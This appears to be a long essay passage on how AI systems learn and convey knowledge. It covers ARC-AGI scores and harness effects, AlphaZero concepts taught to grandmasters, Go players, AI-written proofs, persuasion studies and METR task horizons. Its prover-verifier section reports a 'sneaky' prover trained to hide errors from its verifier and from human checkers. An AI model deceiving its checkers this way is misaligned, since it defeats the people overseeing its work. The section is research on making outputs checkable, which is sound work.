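The opposing view is that a large context window and written notes may be enough. A model that learns well from what it reads could pick up a job from the firm's documents and its own notes, as a new employee does, without any change to its weights. Whether this works probably depends on whether the lessons can be written down. A house rule about delivery charges fits in a sentence, but an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse may draw on thousands of cases, and she might not be able to explain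 it even in a book.

One way to test this view is to give a model with fixed weights an unfamiliar task and see whether it improves with practice. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began when he published his definition of intelligence.

### The puzzles of versions 1 and 2

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which red lines act as mirrors and the solver has to draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around them. Solvers get two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles rely on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, symmetry and counting. Each puzzle has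 its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another.

AI systems did poorly on version 1 for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of ready-made operations. In 2024, a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, which changes a model's weights for one puzzle at a time. A typical method makes extra examples from the puzzle's own pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and trains a copy of the model on them. The program discards the copy after it answers, so it doesn't matter if the training makes the copy forget other things, but nothing it learned carries over to the next puzzle.

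Vahdati and colleagues also describe a network with only 76,000 weights that solved 20% to 34% of version 1 puzzles by training on each puzzle individually. At least some of the puzzles therefore do not require large amounts of stored knowledge.

Reasoning models then improved quickly. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12, mainly because it made fewer parallel attempts. Version 2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules or steps and take people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for version 1. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

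Studies cited by Vahdati and colleagues found that the average online worker solved 77% of version 1's public test puzzles, and the average participant solved 60% of version 2's. The 100% score often credited to people means that at least one person in a group solved each puzzle.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes that practice explains some of the AI scores. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was tested, it was given the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no explanation of which colour each number stood for. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code in ARC puzzles. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, though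 this doesn't show how much its score depended on that.

### The games of version 3

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The player has to try things, watch what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

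Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine lessons from the earlier ones, so a player who forgets the early levels will struggle with the later ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that solved both. If that program could be less than half as long as two separate programs put together, the games were probably too similar. The designers also kept 110 of the 135 games private.

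The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical person who finishes a level takes $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is:

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. A system that needs fewer actions than the person gets only a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. The score doesn't count thinking between moves, so it measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computation it uses.

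This rule makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose a system finishes the first level of every five-level game using three times as many actions as a person, then fails the second. It scores 0.7%, although it has learned something about every game. A more skilled system quadruples its score by going from twice as many actions as a person to the same number.

Here too, the claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

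### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

The best models went from almost complete failure to nearly full marks between March and September 2026. The table shows scores on 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Date | Model | Basic harness, the same for every developer | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
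| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure depends partly on the scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, when models were compared with the second-best of ten people. The ARC Prize Foundation later switched to a more typical player, and Opus 4.6's score is now 0.50%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored lower at first, with 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

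Other models have since caught up with Astra's higher score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 later that month. Comparing these scores with Astra's requires knowing which harness each run used, because the harness changed Astra's score by 37 points.

### What better memory was worth

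OpenAI investigated the effect of the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The model reasons privately before each move, but the basic harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so this left room for about 40 grids, and a game can last hundreds of moves.

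OpenAI then changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. Its weights did not change. OpenAI had an interest in showing its model at its best, but its explanation fits the fall in tokens, because a model that retains its plan doesn't have to keep reconstructing it.

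The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison isn't fair, because Opus 5 played the private games, which are harder, and used the basic harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a more detailed comparison. In the standard harness, Astra chose which notes to carry forward. The other harness preserved its private reasoning and used compaction. Each was tested at six levels of reasoning effort, and these are three of them:

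| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping more of its experience helped Astra much more than extra reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning and the provider's context management beat Astra with maximum reasoning and the standard harness by 34 points. A system that already scores 96.7% has almost no room to improve, so this result doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant when memory is good.

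The result without reasoning also raises doubts about OpenAI's explanation. If the model does no private reasoning, there is none to preserve, so some other difference between the harnesses must account for most of that 61-point gap. Compaction is the obvious candidate. Testing the two settings separately would show how much each contributes.

Better memory also reduced costs. The best run with the provider's context management cost about $340 per game, compared with about $475 for the best standard run. Astra needed little experience but a lot of computation, so both runs cost far more than paying a human tester, who received about $13 per game plus $5 for each game completed.

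These games are good evidence that a model can learn a job without changing its weights, since Astra learned them entirely from its context. But their rules are few, fixed and easy to write down. Astra recorded them in its own compact shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a planned move. It may not be possible to record the nurse's judgement in notes like these.

### Whether the harness belongs to the system

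Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so whether it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depends on what counts as Astra. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, a test of the model alone would be a poor measure of how the product performs for its users. The human brain also has connected parts with different functions, and we don't judge a person's intelligence by testing each part separately.

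Burnell and colleagues admit that if a model's intelligence depends on the harness around it, then a person would become more intelligent when handed a calculator. A tool can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They don't offer a general solution, but they say that human participants should at least have the same tools as the system.

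That rule helps with version 3. The human testers remembered their plans from one move to the next, so a harness that preserves a model's reasoning gives it something people already had. The standard harness leaves the model closer to Henry Molaison's position, with a notepad to make up for the memories it can't keep. The 99.9% is therefore the fairer score for comparing the model with people, although the model could also look back at an exact record of recent moves, which people couldn't.

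The calculator comparison better fits a different harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder and a program to predict the guards' movements. The human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Other harnesses contain human ideas about how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) notes that this software can organise a model's planning and determine whether the model chooses one action or a sequence at a time. A harness built with researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game that the harness's designers knew about. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness apparently supplied a strategy for the first game but no general ability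 to learn.

According to The Decoder, Chollet similarly rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes separate results for its two harnesses. The whole system's score is more useful for choosing a product, but both scores are needed to tell which part of the system improved. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% came mostly from better weights, since the models changed while the harness stayed basic. The further rise to 99.9% came from keeping more of the same model's experience.

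### Learning ability or practice on similar games

With the provider's context management and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. That would make it the more efficient learner if both had started with equally useful knowledge. Chollet's definition also accounts for prior knowledge, which the action count can't measure. For example, a system that had practised on a million similar games might need only a few moves to recognise the type of game.

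The best evidence that practice matters comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after version 3's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on Witness, but by far less than on version 3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

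The model stated the rules before its first move, so it must have relied on something it already knew rather than on experience in that game. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind version 3, replied that one bad result in an unusual game could be an isolated weakness. He added that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 in some of version 3's games, despite a much lower total score. Ning later accepted that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, but by a smaller amount.

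Success on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on version 1, 81.7% on version 2 and only 2.55% on version 3. Learning by acting may be a separate ability, or Thinking Machines may have trained the model on puzzles like the old ones and not on games. These scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

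Low scores can also have causes unrelated to learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public version 3 games as short lines of text, so that players no longer had to interpret large grids. In the text versions, Google's Gemini averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, with medians of 24 and 23. Difficulty with reading grids may explain part of the gap between models and people on the original games. However, five games are a small sample, and the copies weren't exact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

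ARC Prize argues that reading the grid wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1% in one game when given the right harness. But humans built that harness for that game, and it may also have helped the model interpret the grid, so the score doesn't settle whether reading the grid was the obstacle.

A better test of learning would compare games that follow familiar conventions with games that look the same but break them. Suppose a model needs 10 actions for an ordinary level and 60 for one that breaks the usual rules, while people need 20 and 30. The model has more useful habits for the ordinary level, but people are better at learning rules that contradict their habits. If the model needed only 12 actions for the unusual level, practice on similar games would be a much less convincing explanation of its performance.

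## Experiments on passing an AI system's knowledge to people

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't fully explain, like the experienced nurse's judgement. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, which brings the bicycle back into balance. Most good cyclists have never noticed that they do this, and a beginner who learns the rule from a book will still fall off.

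In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. He argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first thinking of a rule and then applying it. People can think of the right rule well or badly, so that thought would need another before it, and so on without end. One of Ryle's examples of knowing how was a person who makes good jokes but can't state any rules for making them.

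If Ryle is right, a system that knows more but can't convey it may be less useful without being less intelligent. A chess champion who lost her speech after a stroke might still win all her games, and few people would call her a less intelligent player. But explaining draws on knowledge that playing doesn't always require. Someone who can say why a move works can often tell when it would stop working. A system that can't give such reasons may have learned only what to do in familiar cases, and so know less than its results suggest.

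A missing explanation doesn't show which of these is true, and sometimes the listener lacks the background to follow one. Researchers can learn more by taking a system that clearly outperforms people, choosing how to present its knowledge, and measuring what people can do afterwards.

### Finding chess ideas inside AlphaZero

Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search, and it has no language. It was trained without human games, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts have close counterparts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

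For every position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a list of coefficients that turns those activations into one score for how strongly the concept is present. To find such vectors, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it examined and rejected. In simplified form, they looked for the simplest vector $v$ that satisfies:

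$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the list after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding the results. The simplest vector has coefficients with the smallest total size, which leaves most at zero.

Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the rejected one. After two moves they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in the preferred line and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred line a higher score after both moves, 0.9 to 0.3 and then 0.8 to 0.2, so the first activation is enough to distinguish the two lines. It might measure how active White's pieces are. For plans that avoid something,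 such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality.

The researchers concentrated on parts of the network where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that grandmasters' games did not. When they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, the activations in one late layer varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The positions from AlphaZero's games were not themselves more varied, so the difference probably came from how the network represented them. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers also selected positions where two strong versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

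This produced many vectors, but most were useless for teaching, some because they represented well-known ideas and others because they applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another AI system could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

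The student learned the retained concepts much faster from positions that illustrated them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples had the same effect as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from an equal number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original concepts would pass both filters.

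### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would play in those puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
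|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

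Schut and colleagues tried to describe this concept in words, roughly as using threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles that illustrate it have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they did so by studying examples, so their knowledge of it would be tacit but could still be taught.

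The sample is very small, and the paper's statistics make the result look more certain than it is. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. But scores could only change by whole puzzles, and eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average can't have a standard error below about 0.3. If studying had no effect, each of the ten scores that changed would be as likely to fall as to rise, and eight or more would rise by chance about 5% of the time.

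The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may simply have learned to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, although they think world champions already look for such moves. A control group could have studied the same number of AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, a comparison the study made for the AI student but not for the grandmasters.

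Scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than strength at chess. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. These players had thought of the idea but misjudged it, and a lesson might only have taught them to trust it in this test. A stronger experiment would let the players use what they learned in games against strong opponents.

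### What Go professionals learned from moves and from analysis

Professional Go players provide far more data, because AI changed their whole profession within a few years. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. They used Leela Zero, a free program much stronger than any person, to compare each move with the program's own choice:

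$$\text{gap} = V(\text{program's move}) - V(\text{player's move})$$

$V$ is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If Leela Zero estimates a 54% chance after the move it would choose and 51% after the move the player chose, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

Go players gained access to AI in two stages. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, but people could see only its moves. Leela Zero appeared in October 2017, and similar programs and teaching tools followed. These let players enter any position, see the estimated chance of winning after each possible move, and follow the sequence of play the program predicted.

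The gap hardly changed between those dates, then fell clearly after October 2017. Almost all of the improvement was in the first 50 moves of a game, with no visible change in moves 51 to 140. Professionals who were doing military service and couldn't use the programs didn't improve, which makes it less likely that the other players improved for reasons unrelated to the programs.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn more from an AI system's reasoning than from its moves alone. That is plausible, but other things changed at the same time. Players had only a limited collection of AlphaGo's finished games, whereas they could use the later programs to analyze their own mistakes as often as they liked. They may also have needed more than a year to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. To isolate the value of the analysis, researchers would need to give two groups equal access to a program and hide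 its estimates and continuations from one of them.

The programs' "reasoning" also contained no reasons in the ordinary sense. A player could see that one move gave a 54% chance of winning and another 51%, along with the likely continuations, but had to work out why the first was better. Experts could turn this evidence into an explanation, but a beginner looking at the same screen might learn only which move to copy.

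Professional Go players did more than copy moves from AI programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the program KataGo to analyse 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo and rose substantially afterwards. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, improved by a similar amount, which would not have happened if players had only memorised the best moves.

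Their play also improved between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before, so players could no longer rely on memorised openings. They also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommended line. These results suggest that players learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions, though before-and-after data can't show exactly what.

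Players also became better at trying new moves. Before the superhuman programs, the first move in a game that broke with all previous games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's index of quality. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse. Players may have borrowed good new moves from the programs, or used the programs to test their ideas before a game.

How much someone learns also depends on the learner. Choi (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that Go players of all levels learned from AI, but younger players improved more, and less skilled players benefited more from using it. The published study covered nearly 750,000 moves, according to Treacy (2025), in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*. The same program therefore conveys more to some people than to others, so researchers comparing two systems' communicability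 need to test both with similar learners.

### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

A language model can use words, but people may still find them hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems can make its written solutions harder for people to check. The training rewards any text that leads to a correct result, so it gives the model no reason to include a step that a reader needs but the model doesn't.

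Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained several models together. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned a reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. After each round, the verifier trained on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, which made it harder to fool in the next round.

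The small verifier represented a human reader who knows less than the prover. As training progressed, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although no person took part in the training. A model trained only for correct answers solved more problems than the clearer model, so the clearer model would rank lower on a benchmark that scores final answers.

People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, because the prover had learned to hide its mistakes well enough to fool them too. So a solution that is easy to read isn't necessarily easy to check, and a test of clear writing has to include wrong solutions.

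The experiment was possible because it used school mathematics problems whose answers the researchers already knew. With unsolved problems, they couldn't have told the verifier when its judgments were right. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so a clear solution can teach people the subject without showing them how the model works.

### Proofs that are correct but hard to understand

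In research mathematics, unknown answers are less of an obstacle because a computer can sometimes check a proof that no person has read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

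Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the earlier ones. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The others may contain ordinary mistakes. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen more.

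Such checks are needed even when an AI system writes confidently. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the mathematicians tried existing AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up when experts reviewed them.

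A Lean check removes most doubts about the steps of a proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If a definition in the Lean version accidentally describes objects that can't exist, a theorem about all such objects is true but worthless. Techno-Science points out that a formal check also can't establish whether a result is new or important.

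A correct proof can also be too hard to read for people to learn from it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one mathematician's reaction to one paper, but OpenAI seems to recognise the problem. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the company plans to improve the citations and exposition in future releases. People had already edited one paper, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

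Mathematicians faced a similar difficulty long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians came to accept the result but complained that the proof didn't help them understand why four colours are enough.

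A mathematician can use a verified theorem without understanding its proof, as an engineer uses a formula from a handbook. Understanding matters when the next problem is slightly different, because someone who knows the proof's main idea can see which assumption it depends on and whether another argument could avoid that assumption. The test given to the grandmasters could be adapted to measure this understanding. Mathematicians would try some related problems, study either the original manuscript or a rewritten one, and then try more problems of the same kind. If the rewritten version helped and the original did not, the rewriting would have made the proof more communicable without changing the theorem.

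An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to release the manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group hasn't endorsed the results, and that reviews of major claims usually take months or years. If many of the proofs are right, they will be strong evidence that the model can solve hard problems. This is true even if a paper is unreadable, though readers then have to work out much of the explanation themselves.

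### Concepts that a model can put into words

Judging explanations by their effect on readers doesn't show how much a model could have said. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by examining activations inside Anthropic's Claude. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how a pattern of activations affects the words the model later produces, averaged over many contexts.

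Suppose strengthening a pattern makes the word "Paris" more likely later in hundreds of otherwise unrelated texts. The lens would then associate that pattern with Paris, even in a conversation where the model hasn't mentioned the city. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the result as a map of what the model is "poised to verbalize". The probes in the experiments on hidden knowledge, by contrast, can detect information whether or not the model is ready to say it.

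Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can report these patterns, reason with them and use them flexibly, while most of its other processing is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with people, who control their breathing and posture without awareness but can describe a plan to go shopping. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say the patterns are in a band of the network's middle layers.

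The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness in which a "global workspace" in the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Gurnee's team kept revising its report partly in response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory. Hugging Face's *J-Space* argues that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Whether Claude's knowledge can be passed to people doesn't depend on whether it has them.

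A language model also has knowledge it can put into words and processing it can't describe. Researchers could in principle compare two models to see which can put more of what it uses into words. But naming a concept is only part of explaining it. A model might be ready to say "Paris" and still be unable to explain how it reached that answer. The lens identifies patterns by their effect on words, so it is also likely to be less useful for ideas that have no name, such as AlphaZero's plans.

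### Explaining and persuading

A person who changes their mind after talking to an AI system may have understood something new, or may only have found the system convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their subjects, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

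The AI system's advantage came largely from its capacity to supply more information faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, experts could match it after coaching. The effect extended to behaviour, with AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

These experiments measured opinions and donations. They didn't test whether people could check the claims or apply them to a new question. Supplying information can help people understand a subject, but a fast stream of facts might make the claims harder to check, because a reader has time to examine only a few.

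A more persuasive assistant can be a worse explainer. In an invented example, two assistants each give a reader 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The first is so convincing that the reader accepts 95 answers, 76 right and 19 wrong. The second shows its reasoning in a form the reader can check, and the reader accepts 76 answers, 72 right and 4 wrong. The reader accepts more answers from the first assistant but makes the correct decision, accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, in only 77 cases, compared with 88 for the second. If readers were surveyed on which assistant convinced them more often, the results would wrongly favor the first as the better explainer.

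## What AI systems in everyday work show

When a firm's output rises after it adopts a newer AI model, the model is rarely the only thing that has changed. The software around the model may have new tools, and employees have had more practice and may trust the system with harder jobs. Unlike a benchmark, which can test two models on identical questions, a firm can't repeat the same year with the older model to see how much of the rise came from the newer one.

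In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much each of three successive Claude models had raised output at a software company whose developers used AI coding tools. As a check, they added a fictitious release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so a fictitious release on almost any date in that period would have appeared to raise output.

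Observation can still show whether gains on tests carry over to finished work, and at what stage they shrink. It gives weaker evidence about which of the four ingredients caused a gain or is missing.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks that are closer to work than most benchmark questions, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The main result for each model is its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

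METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of each task. For the rest, METR relies mainly on experts' estimates. The model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, in a harness that METR has chosen to suit it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

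$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\,b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, $P(t)$ is the model's predicted chance of success, and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the value of $t$ at which this chance is one half. The number $b$ controls how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These give a $b$ of about 0.58, so the curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new horizons were generally within the original margins of error.

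These percentages are averages over quite different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A longer horizon also doesn't show what improved, since better weights, more thinking compute or a better harness could each lengthen it.

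### What 50% and 80% reliability mean at work

A system that fails half the time can still save work if someone can check its results quickly. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks that each take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, or about 482 hours in total. The AI system attempts all of them, and an employee checks each result and redoes the 50 failures by hand. If each check takes half an hour, the employee spends about 291 hours. If each check takes three hours, the employee spends about 541 hours, which is longer than doing all the tasks by hand. At this failure rate, the system saves time only if checking a result takes less than half as long as doing the task.

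Even 80% accuracy is low when nobody checks the model's work. If a job has five steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets the whole job right only 33% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Newer models have longer horizons at both success rates, but the gap between the two remains. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. Extrapolating Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

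### When models outgrow the tasks

The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and at 14 of 20 sixteen-hour tasks. Its success rate never drops to 50%, so the curve has to be extended beyond the longest task, and it reaches 50% at about 91 hours. If the model had solved 15 of the 20 instead, the estimated horizon would be 256 hours, almost three times as long.

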